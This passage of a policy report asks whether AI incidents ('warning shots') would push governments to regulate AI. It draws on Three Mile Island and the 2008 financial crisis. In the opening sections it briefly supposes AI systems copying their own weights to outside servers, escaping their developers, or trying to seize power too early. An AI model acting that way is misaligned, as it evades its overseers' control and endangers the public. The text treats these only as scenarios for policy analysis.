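One reply is that people often change their minds about a danger after a vivid event, and that abstract predictions move them much less. Politicians are unlikely to be different.

The nuclear example is also less reassuring than it seems. Governments that understood the bomb in advance responded by building it. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to disarm, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. Fear for their survival made both governments take the technology extremely seriously, but they kept developing it.

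Some politicians already talk as the optimists would hope. If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* collects their statements, including one that urges people to heed experts who rank AI with nuclear war as a threat to humanity. It adds that much more progress is needed. Politicians give up little by making such statements, so the statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe. The optimists would have much better evidence if leaders gave up a military or commercial advantage to reduce the risk. It would seriously weaken the optimists' argument if leaders showed that they expected AI to threaten their own lives, for example by preparing shelters for themselves, and still let development continue unchecked.

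### What alarms security officials

If a model copied its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to an outside server, an AI researcher might see the clearest warning imaginable, while an official without that background might conclude that something odd happened and the company fixed it. On this view, governments will react to events that fit existing ideas of national security, such as an AI system that designs a new weapon of mass destruction, finds software flaws that impress intelligence agencies or suddenly improves a rival's armed forces.

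The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed policymakers in 2026, as this view would predict. But a government that sees AI as a powerful weapon may seek better defences or the weapon itself, and these are the wrong remedies for anyone worried about losing control of AI.

The best reply to the view that governments respond only to familiar security threats is that officials can learn which technical signs matter. Researchers could persuade intelligence analysts to list the signs of a dangerous AI system in a briefing for the president. If two of those signs appeared six months later, the analysts would report in the next briefing that a prediction had come true, which security officials know how to interpret. Strong government action after a model copied itself, with no weapon, hack or foreign rival involved, would be evidence against the view.

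### Grading the likely incidents

Supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI have tried to grade types of possible incidents against seven criteria, marking each as pass, uncertain or fail. They ask whether an incident is likely, comes early enough to act on, is vivid, happens suddenly, surprises people, is blamed on AI, and produces a backlash against AI development. They add an eighth criterion, that a good policy response is ready, but do not grade it because it depends little on the type of incident.

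| Type of incident | What would help it work | What would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Vivid, sudden and unexpected | AI's role is hard to prove; the disease absorbs governments while AI work continues; people want AI to help fight it |
| AI in military command systems | Already in use | Much of it is secret and gradual; commanders value the extra speed |
| Armed robots used by soldiers or police | Frightening footage | They arrive in stages; people may blame the police or the manufacturer; robots can spare soldiers' lives |
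| Drones with software written by AI | One drone might defeat ten older ones | It may look like normal progress, and attracts investment |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Disrupts daily life; AI's role may be fairly easy to detect | People are used to cyberattacks; the obvious remedy is more AI for defence |

None of the five does well on backlash. In each case, the event that shows AI is dangerous also gives somebody a reason to want more of it. The graders conclude that perhaps no warning shot would produce an adequate response.

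These grades are judgements that depend on what the graders want. Someone who would be satisfied with strict security rules for AI developers, and does not want a halt, would grade a cyberattack much higher. The graders also judge each incident separately, although they accept that several incidents and some imperfect laws might together produce effective control. Binding limits on AI development after a single cyberattack would be strong evidence against their pessimism.

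Their demand for surprise and Elmore's view that people must know beforehand what an event would mean can both be right, though they appear to conflict. A probability calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 1% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and then an incident occurs that had a 1% chance of happening if AI is fairly safe. If the minister has learned to expect such incidents from dangerous AI, and gives this one a 50% chance of happening if AI is extremely dangerous, the minister's estimate of the danger rises to about 34%. If the minister has no idea what dangerous AI would look like and puts that chance at only 2%, the estimate rises to only about 2%. An incident persuades people when it is surprising under their current view but expected under an alternative, which Elmore's public education is meant to supply.

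This may partly explain why sceptics in one forecasting study said that even a series of deadly disasters would barely raise their estimate of the risk. But such estimates also depend on how people expect society to respond. Participants who were already worried about AI said the disasters would lower their estimate, apparently because they expected a strong response. The study therefore doesn't show how alarmed the sceptics would be, and the worried group seems to have expected more from warning shots than Soares does.

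### A response that speeds AI up

A strong response could also make the danger worse. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses the example of Sputnik, a shock that led to "a sprint" rather than restraint. Before the launch, Congress had given the National Science Foundation, a new research funding agency, $3.5 million in its first full year, about a tenth of what its leading advocate had proposed. Less than a year after the launch, Congress passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the foundation's budget was three times its earlier level.

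Tan argues that fear of catastrophe would not slow a race between two states, however large the catastrophe. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that the first state to deploy a successful system gains 100 and the other gets nothing. Deployment costs 10, and there is a 20% chance that the system causes a catastrophe costing each state 1,000. The state that goes first can expect

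0.8 × 100 − 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −130.

If a state lets its rival go first, its expected payoff is −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. It therefore goes first, although both states would be better off if neither did. If the catastrophe costs 10,000 instead, the expected payoff is −1,930 for going first and −2,000 for letting the rival go first. Going first is still better by 70, because each state suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it. A warning shot might raise the estimated chance of catastrophe above 20%, but in this example a state would drop out of the race only if it put that chance above 90%.

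The result depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead anyway. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose whether to start racing. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. A public incident could help if it convinced each government that the other was now frightened too. Tan also proposes sharing the prize. If the two states in the example split the prize of 100 equally, going first is worth −170 and waiting is worth −160, so neither gains by hurrying.

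A shock can also lead to restraint. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, although they continued to build weapons. Sputnik was a rival's success, while the missile crisis was a disaster that both sides narrowly avoided. A cyberattack by a rival's AI would look more like Sputnik, and a system that escaped from its own developers might look more like the missile crisis.

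Emergency funding for a national AI project would support the worry that an incident would lead governments to speed up AI development, while an agreement between rivals to cap their training runs would count against it. As of late September, governments had responded to the incidents of 2026 mostly by "debating, drafting and waiting", according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Yet the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those calling for more oversight.

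### Disasters from weaker systems

If Anyone Builds It argues that a disaster humanity survives will almost certainly come from an AI system much weaker than the ones its authors fear most, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. It also argues that danger does not grow in proportion to ability, since an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Developers could therefore use a disaster as a reason to build better models. After a bioweapon attack, for example, they might say the world urgently needed a more capable AI to defend against pandemics.

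One reader of Elmore's essay thought accidents would still be useful, mainly because engineers would learn from them, as they do from plane crashes. If Anyone Builds It doubts this. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They understood every part of the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Regulators would then struggle to write a rule against the specific fault, although they could still restrict the development of such models altogether.

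Other writers expect AI failures to be more useful as warnings. They argue that intelligent people do foolish things and current AI systems combine great ability with strange mistakes, so a flawed system might try to seize power too early, fail and frighten governments into cooperating. If this led countries whose officials had never worried about superintelligence to ban it, *If Anyone Builds It* would have been too pessimistic. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that even a minor disaster could lead to a ban, but only if people in governments around the world were ready to use the disaster. It advises governments to halt frontier development now, on the evidence they already have.

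## Three Mile Island and nuclear regulation

The partial meltdown in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, was close to the warning shot that many AI safety plans assume. It alarmed the country, killed few people, if any, and happened while there was still time to make other US reactors safer.

### The accident and the first five days

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators of Unit 2, one of the plant's two reactors. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened as pressure rose in the cooling system, both as designed, but the valve then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, and the operators assumed it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear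 Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, no instrument showed the water level around the core. A gauge suggested that the system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. The core overheated, and about half of it melted.

A similar chain of events had begun in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator closed a backup valve in time. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of President Carter's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, found that a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had urged the company to give operators clear instructions after an earlier accident of this kind. The engineer wrote 13 months before Three Mile Island, but no new instructions followed. The near miss at Davis-Besse had almost the same cause as the Three Mile Island accident, but it changed nothing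 because only specialists knew about it.

The NRC understood little of what was happening. *Three Mile Island*, a 2004 history by the NRC's historian, Samuel Walker, quotes the agency's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, comparing himself and Pennsylvania's governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". On Friday, March 30, NRC officials misread a burst of radiation and recommended an immediate evacuation. The governor, Richard Thornburgh, instead advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, NRC staff feared that a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor would explode. They had asked outside experts how bad an explosion would be before establishing whether the bubble contained free oxygen, without which it could not burn. Before staff were sure, on Sunday afternoon, that it contained none, commissioners in Washington had been preparing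 to recommend that everyone within two miles leave.

Some of the relief work went much better. Federal officials wanted potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, but could not find enough nearby. A manufacturer agreed to make it without a written contract and called in its workers at 1 a.m. on Saturday. The first 11,000 bottles were on an Air Force jet by 8 that evening. The state never handed them out because the measured radiation doses were far too low to justify it.

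The roughly 2 million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. One projection cited by the President's Commission was 0.7 extra cancer deaths among them, which means about a 50% chance of no deaths and a 35% chance of one. Some 325,000 of them would eventually die of cancer anyway, so nobody could detect the extra deaths. A team from the University of North Carolina argued in 1997 that the accident had increased leukaemia and lung cancer. But researchers at the University of Pittsburgh tracked 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant, and by 1998 they had found nearly the same number of cancer deaths as they expected.

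### What Washington changed

Carter announced the inquiry eight days after the accident. He gave it six months and chose John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to chair it. The White House kept out anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power.

The Kemeny Commission reported on October 30, 1979. It found the equipment good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". It did not blame only the operators, whose training was shallow and whose written procedures were confusing. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Engineers had studied huge pipe breaks, which machines must handle in seconds, and neglected small leaks, which people have to diagnose. The commission also thought that the NRC sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety,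 and that utilities had come to treat compliance with the agency's enormous rulebook as if it were safety.

The White House staff fully endorsed 38 of the commission's 44 recommendations. *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989), the NRC's ten-year review, records what happened to them.

| Recommendation | Outcome by 1989 |
|---|---|
| Make operator training and licensing stricter | Adopted, with simulators at the utilities' disposal and a higher pass mark |
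| Learn systematically from events at all plants | Adopted; a new NRC office opened in 1979 |
| Make new licences depend on emergency plans | Adopted in 1980 |
| Replace the NRC's five commissioners with one administrator | Rejected; the chairman gained powers in 1980, and a bill passed the Senate in 1988 but not the House |
| Create an outside committee to watch the NRC and the industry | Created in March 1980, abolished after its report of July 1981 |
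| Let the NRC's independent safety advisers intervene in licensing hearings | Rejected; the advisers themselves opposed it |

Most of the changes to equipment, training and planning went through, but most of the changes to who held power did not. Four of the five commissioners opposed replacing them with a single administrator. Carter's advisers thought this would politicise safety decisions, and they found no support for it among key members of Congress. Hendrie took the blame and Carter removed him as chairman, but he stayed on as a commissioner and the commission survived, as Boin and his colleagues would expect.

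The commission came close to recommending a moratorium on new construction permits. By then the NRC had suspended new permits and operating licences while it worked out its reforms. On December 7 Carter supported the pause but urged the agency to end it within six months, because oil prices were rising and he did not think the country could give up nuclear power. The NRC resumed licensing for low-power tests in February 1980 and for full-power operation that August.

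The detailed work began well before Kemeny reported. An NRC task force formed in May 1979 had issued its first recommendations for operating plants by July, according to the *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report*. These included adding instruments to show whether the relief valve was open and how much coolant covered the core. In 1980 the NRC combined the findings of the inquiries into an action plan, and then into a list of requirements for each plant. It also installed direct telephone lines from every plant to its headquarters and expanded a programme, begun in 1977, that stationed inspectors at plants full time. Progress was hard for outsiders to follow, and in July 1985 the Government Accountability Office was still asking the NRC to tell Congress how far it and the utilities had got, in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned*.

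Emergency planning changed most. Before the accident, authorities had to be able to protect residents only within two miles of Three Mile Island, yet during the crisis the NRC discussed evacuating people up to 20 miles away. An August 1980 rule required plans for direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles of a plant and for contaminated food within about fifty. No new plant could get an operating licence without a satisfactory plan. The rule gave states and counties something close to a veto, as the industry had feared, because the plans depended on their cooperation. Suffolk County in New York later refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which closed in 1989 without selling power commercially.

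The reforms went ahead before anyone knew how bad the accident had been. Days after the accident, the NRC estimated that 2% to 15% of the core was damaged and that melting was insignificant. Engineers first got a camera inside the reactor in 1982 and did not have strong evidence of melting until 1985. Regulators could act because they knew how the accident had started, even though they had underestimated the damage.

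### Hostages of each other

The NRC fined the plant's operator $155,000, a record at the time. Without a legal cap, the fine would have been $725,000. Both amounts were small compared with the cleanup, which cost about $1 billion, and the loss of the reactor, which never ran again. Other utilities saw that another company's mistake could cost them as much, since another meltdown anywhere might close every plant in the country.

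Within two weeks of the accident, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities had set up a committee to coordinate a response. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body funded by the utilities, opened in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million. INPO writes standards for running a plant and sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to inspect each one. The teams watch people work, check equipment and records, and then grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but has traditionally disclosed them to the chief executives at their annual meeting, a practice scholars have called "management by embarrassment". The head of a badly run utility has to face everyone else whose business is at risk.

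Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes appalling safety practices before 1979 and a transformation afterwards, which INPO did much to bring about. Utilities complied mainly because an accident at one company's plant would hurt them all, but also because they hoped that policing themselves would keep the NRC out of their management. The NRC could also close a plant, which INPO could not. When the NRC learned in 1987 that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty, it shut the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the utility's board into replacing its chief executive. INPO is therefore evidence that self-regulation can work with a strong regulator behind it, but it is weak evidence of how an industry would behave without one.

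*Three Mile Island* reports that emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' exposure to radiation fell steadily across the industry after the mid-1980s. Plants produced 50% to 60% of their maximum output in the 1970s and reached 70% a decade later. Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway as operators gained experience, and there were no unreformed plants for comparison.

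The accident record also suggests that safety improved. American reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years when Unit 2 melted, and they have run for more than 4,000 since without another meltdown. At one meltdown per 500 reactor-years, about eight would have been expected. But a rate based on a single accident is unreliable, and if Unit 2 was very unlucky, the later record could look the same without any reform. Bad luck is a less likely explanation given the Kemeny Commission's view that such an accident was "eventually inevitable" with the training and procedures of the time.

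### Whether the accident ended reactor building

The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* gives the familiar account, in which the meltdown began America's turn away from nuclear energy, utilities cancelled dozens of reactor orders, and new NRC rules made the remaining plants far more expensive. If this account is right, a single warning shot nearly stopped a powerful industry, and AI safety advocates could hope for the same effect on AI.

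The decline of American nuclear power began before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities placed their last order for a reactor in 1978, a year before the accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. Even Devanney, who laments the industry's failure in *The anti nukes scuppered nuclear*, says that nuclear power in the United States died in the mid-1970s.

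*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by Koomey and Hultman, explains what else had gone wrong for the US nuclear industry. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, and utilities had ordered plants expecting this to continue. After the oil shocks, growth fell to around 3%. Utilities normally want 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates reached about 20% just as these expensive plants needed financing. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers. France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs, without any comparable accident.

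This evidence rules out the accident as the sole cause, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The other 60% of cancellations came later, and a plant abandoned in 1982 may have been cancelled because of interest rates, the new rules or both. Hultman and Koomey accept that the rules raised costs for plants already under construction. The accident may also have discouraged a revival in the 1990s, which figures on earlier orders can't show. Construction did continue, however, and the NRC granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the decade after the pause.

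The accident did reduce public support for nuclear power. In a New York Times–CBS poll, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants in July 1977, and 46% did a week after the meltdown. The 1977 figure complicates Baumgartner and Jones's claim that Americans had turned against nuclear power by the mid-1970s. Investors and regulators may have lost confidence first, with much of the public following only in 1979. Even then, 65% told Gallup they opposed closing all existing reactors.

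### Whether the response overshot

The Three Mile Island accident may have killed nobody, but it led to years of expensive regulation. Fossil fuel plants supplied much of the electricity that unbuilt reactors would have produced, and air pollution from those plants kills people every year. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) estimates that 2.3 million premature deaths could have been avoided if nuclear power had grown as planned.

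The estimate of 2.3 million deaths starts from an official goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000. In 1979 the United States had 72 reactors in operation and another 92 with construction permits, a total of 164, and utilities had stopped ordering more. Most of those deaths therefore can't be attributed to the accident.

Unit 1 at Three Mile Island was shut for refuelling on the day of the accident and was undamaged, but it did not restart until October 1985. Running at 60% of its roughly 800-megawatt capacity, it would have produced about 27 terawatt-hours in those six and a half years. If coal plants made up the whole difference and their pollution killed 20 people per terawatt-hour, a round figure of the order that researchers have estimated for coal, then keeping the reactor idle killed about 550 people. That is several hundred times the number of deaths the commission projected from the accident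 itself.

The NRC had reasons to delay Unit 1's restart. Two of the unit's shift supervisors had cheated in their licensing exams in 1981, and the operating company was later convicted of falsifying leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident. If the main lesson of the accident was that people and management matter as much as equipment, the agency could hardly ignore this misconduct. Lawsuits added to the delay. Still, a wait of six and a half years is hard to defend on health grounds alone.

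The overshoot argument is much weaker for the safety reforms themselves. A response should be in proportion to the danger an accident reveals, which may be far greater than the harm it did. The Kemeny Commission thought the containment building would probably have held even in a full meltdown, but it could not be certain, and it had examined only one plant. Chernobyl, seven years later, showed how much worse a reactor accident could be, although that reactor had a more dangerous design and no comparable containment. Better management also seems to have made plants more productive. A reactor that runs at 70% of capacity instead of 55% generates 27% more electricity, which reduces the need for coal. The argument for overshoot is strongest for the idling of Unit 1, the finished plants that never opened, and some of the changes imposed on half-built plants.

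### Judging the response

By the five tests, the response to Three Mile Island was decisive action against the danger of another meltdown. It was prompt: the first recommendations came within four months, and most of the main rules were in place within two years. The NRC's requirements were binding because it could refuse a licence or close a plant. They were also well aimed, since they dealt with training, control rooms and the failure to learn from near misses.

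People disagree more about whether the response was large enough. A year after the accident, critics quoted in Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* were dismayed at how little had changed. The commission had warned that technical fixes would fail if the same organisations applied them with the same attitudes. The later safety figures suggest that attitudes changed enough without a new structure at the top.

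The response has lasted, though with less force. INPO, the resident inspectors and the emergency drills still exist. But in 1985 one NRC commissioner accused the majority of "open hostility to the regulatory mission of this agency", as the Project On Government Oversight recounts in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that a Republican Congress began weakening enforcement in the 1990s. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where a near miss in 1977 had been ignored, found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had let the plant postpone the inspection that found the hole.

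Much of this success depended on conditions that don't hold for AI. The NRC already existed, with engineers, inspectors and legal powers, so most of the reforms needed no new law. No American agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors. The NRC oversaw 72 reactors and knew where each one was, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once its weights are public. Investigators could also interview the operators and trace the accident to a particular valve.

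Caution also had few drawbacks in 1979. Demand for electricity was well below forecasts, so few utilities urgently needed a new reactor, and the United States was not racing a rival to build them. The utilities mostly sold power in separate territories and lost little by sharing their mistakes. AI companies compete for the same customers and may see a competitor's accident as an opportunity. They would have a stake in each other's safety only if they expected the government to restrict all of them after one company's failure.

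The other reactors were also similar enough to Unit 2 that a better gauge or a clearer procedure could prevent the same accident elsewhere. An AI incident would probably involve a model that its developer would soon replace with a more capable one, which might fail differently.

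## The 2008 financial crisis: fast rescue and slow reform

In 2008 American officials had strong emergency powers to rescue financial firms but much weaker powers to make those firms safer, whereas the NRC already had most of the powers it needed to prevent another accident after Three Mile Island. Officials committed hundreds of billions of dollars within weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Preventing another crisis took a new law and some 400 new rules, and regulators were still rewriting bank capital rules in December 2026.

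### Six months' notice

Lenders had given mortgages to huge numbers of Americans who were unlikely to repay them, and banks had turned the loans into securities and sold them around the world. When house prices fell, nobody could tell who would bear the losses. Two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in the summer of 2007. In August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, responded by making its loans to banks cheaper.

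Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008, when lenders stopped renewing its short-term loans. Over a weekend the Fed arranged for JPMorgan Chase to buy the firm and agreed to lend about $29 billion against mortgage assets that JPMorgan did not want. The near-failure was a warning shot, because anyone following the news could see that a big investment bank might go under within a week, and six months passed before the next one failed.

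Officials spent those months mostly preparing relief. The Fed began lending to other investment banks and sent staff to monitor them. In April, Treasury officials drafted a plan to buy bad assets from banks, with buying bank shares as one of the alternatives. In July, Congress let the Treasury put money into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages, and the government took control of both on September 7. But nobody made the investment banks raise enough capital, and Congress didn't create an orderly way to close one. Lehman, which had $639 billion in assets and many of the same weaknesses as Bear Stearns, filed for bankruptcy on September 15.

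### Rescue without a new law

The next day the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company. AIG was an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities. Investors were also pulling cash out of money market funds, which many people treated like bank accounts, because one fund had lost money on Lehman's debt. On September 19 the Treasury guaranteed the funds, using a $50 billion pool that existed to stabilise the dollar.

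The Fed could act this fast because of section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, added in 1932. In "unusual and exigent circumstances", if five board members agreed, the Fed could lend to almost any business that had adequate collateral and could not borrow elsewhere. It did not need a vote in Congress, and because a central bank creates the money it lends, it did not need a budget either. Before the crisis, it had last made loans under this section in 1936.

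Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Fed, said in April 2008 that the Bear Stearns rescue had taken the Fed to the very edge of its lawful powers. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Fed had no authority to demand AIG's shares, but an appeals court threw out the ruling two years later because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim. Others complained that the Fed had done too little. Its leaders said the law barred them from saving Lehman because it lacked enough collateral. The economist Laurence Ball later examined the records and argued that Lehman had enough. If he is right, officials could lawfully have prevented the worst failure of the crisis but chose not to.

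Congress later narrowed both powers. It barred the Treasury from using the dollar fund for such guarantees again. Since 2010 the Fed has needed the Treasury secretary's approval for emergency loans and can make them only through programmes open to many firms.

### The $700 billion

The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, concluded that lending could not save banks whose losses had used up their capital. On September 20 he sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, with no court review. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version by 228 to 205 on September 29. The Dow Jones share index fell 778 points that day, about 7%. The Senate passed a revised bill two days later, and the House approved it by 263 to 171 on October 3. President Bush signed it within hours.

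By then officials were already changing the plan. Suppose a bank with $100 of assets and $4 of capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) loses $3. If the Treasury buys some of its bad assets at their true value, the bank still has only $1 of capital, but if the Treasury buys $4 of new shares, the bank has $5. Asset purchases raise a weak bank's capital only when the government overpays, and in October 2008 nobody knew what the assets were worth. Britain announced on October 8 that it would invest in its banks, and on October 14 the Treasury said it would spend up to $250 billion on bank shares, half of it on nine large banks. The law allowed this because it let Paulson buy any financial instrument that he and the Fed's chairman thought necessary. Legislators had voted for asset purchases and got share purchases instead, but a narrower law would have tied the Treasury to a plan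 that worked badly.

The Treasury eventually paid out about $443 billion and lost about $31 billion of it. It made a profit on the banks.

### Dodd-Frank and its deadlines

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law meant to prevent another crisis, on July 21, 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. It subjected banks with more than $50 billion in assets to stricter supervision, created a procedure for closing large financial firms that were failing, and set up a bureau to protect borrowers. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, an otherwise gloomy account by the Columbia law professor John Coffee (2018), says the act addressed most of the critical gaps in American financial regulation. But Congress left most of the details to regulators and gave them deadlines.

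The law firm Davis Polk kept count. Its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) and the reports that followed in 2013, 2014 and 2016 give these figures for rules whose deadlines had passed:

| July of | Deadlines passed | Rule final | Rule not final | Share final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 221 | 85 | 136 | 38% |
| 2013 | 279 | 107 | 172 | 38% |
| 2014 | 280 | 153 | 127 | 55% |
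| 2016 | 271 | 210 | 61 | 77% |

These figures overstate how punctual the regulators were. Davis Polk called a deadline missed only if the rule was still unfinished on the date of its report, so a rule that came out two years late counted as final, according to InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011). But Congress had set a timetable that no agency could have kept. Progress varied by agency. According to Fortune's *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished* (2014), the regulator of futures markets had finished 50 of its 60 rules, while the Securities and Exchange Commission had finished 42 of 95.

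Lobbying helped delay one of the best-known rules, the Volcker rule, until July 2015. The rule bars banks from trading securities for their own profit, so that they don't risk depositors' money. The original version presumed that a bank was trading for its own profit if it held a security for less than 60 days, but regulators dropped that presumption in 2019.

Regulators never adopted the rule on bankers' pay. Coffee considers pay an important cause of the crisis, because bankers earned bonuses for closing deals that might fail later. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses. In 2011, regulators proposed making the largest banks defer part of their executives' bonuses, and a 2016 draft would have deferred up to 60% for four years. They had shelved the project by 2018.

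### The 2018 rollback and Silicon Valley Bank

In May 2018 Congress, with support from both parties, raised the asset threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, which released about two dozen banks. Coffee accepts that $50 billion was probably too low, but points out that Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before the crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds.

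Silicon Valley Bank, which also fell between them, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. The Fed's own review partly blamed the 2018 law and how the Fed had applied it. The original rules might not have saved the bank, because it lost money on safe government-backed bonds when interest rates rose. The Fed's stress tests, which estimate whether banks could survive a severe recession, had done little to test for that risk. Regulators again acted very fast, closing the bank on a Friday and guaranteeing all its deposits by Sunday evening.

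### Basel III

The most important preventive measure was a requirement that banks hold more capital. A bank with $3 of capital for every $100 of assets fails if those assets lose 4% of their value, while a bank with $8 survives. In 2010 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators from the main financial centres, agreed on tougher standards known as Basel III. These standards are not legally binding, so each country has to write its own rules, and American regulators adopted most of theirs in 2013. The old standards required a bank to hold common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, worth only 2% of its assets, weighted by risk. Basel III raised this to 7%, including a buffer that banks can draw on in bad times, and set higher requirements for the largest banks.

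The largest American banking groups did build up capital, raising common equity from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12% in 2016. This increase overstates the effect of the reform, because losses had depleted the banks' capital by early 2009 and investors would have demanded stronger banks after the crisis anyway. But capital stayed up, whereas it normally falls once profits return and memories of a crisis fade.

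The final part of Basel III has gone less well. The committee revised its methods for measuring risk in 2017, and American regulators proposed their version in 2023. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements by 16% for the banking groups it covered. After fierce opposition from the banks, the Fed suggested a 9% increase for the very largest in 2024, but that was not adopted either. Regulators started again in March 2026, and Roland's *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (2026) reports that the new proposals would slightly lower existing requirements.

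Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had led the 2023 effort, objected to a part of the plan that cut capital requirements for the largest banks by $33 billion. "I cannot see a justification for such a reduction," he wrote in a statement published that day (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, replied in effect that the cut was modest, since it expected capital to stay substantially higher than before the crisis (OCC, 2026). The figures support the OCC, because a large bank that had to hold $100 of capital would still have to hold about $95, and its pre-crisis minimum was far lower. Barr's worry makes more sense if it was about the direction of policy, since the same regulators were also softening the stress tests. In September the Fed voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to ask for public comment on the scenarios each year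 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On December 1 Michelle Bowman, who is in charge of supervision at the Fed, told Congress that she expected a final vote on the capital rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). That would be 16 years after the Basel Committee first agreed on Basel III.

### Whether crisis laws erode or stick

*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) argues that financial reform follows a cycle, the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A crash makes the public angry enough to overcome the banks' resistance, and a strong law passes. Then attention fades, as Downs would expect, and the banks wear the law away. They are few and have a lot at stake, so they organise much more easily than millions of investors and taxpayers who each have a little at stake. A politician can organise the public for a while during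 a crisis, but the banks are still there afterwards. Coffee therefore calls preventing the next crash "a political orphan". Even pension funds and unions, which often speak for investors, may side with the banks, because safer banking can mean fewer loans and jobs.

Missed deadlines, the abandoned pay rule and the 2018 rollback all fit Coffee's theory, which he published before most of them happened. The timing fits less well. By his own reckoning, the banking laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century before serious erosion, while Dodd-Frank lasted a few years, so the theory is not much use for forecasting how long a reform will last. He suggests that the public understood the villains of 1929 better. He also suggests that one party can capture Congress and undo a law, whereas nobody can capture the whole European Union, where reform was slower but had not gone into reverse by 2018. The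 EU has since postponed part of its final Basel rules because the Americans had not adopted theirs, so even a regulator that resists its own banks may give way to competition from abroad. Post-crisis reforms were also stricter in some parts of American finance than in others. In *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, James (2022) traces the differences between banking and asset management partly to what regulators thought regulation was for, rather than to lobbying alone.

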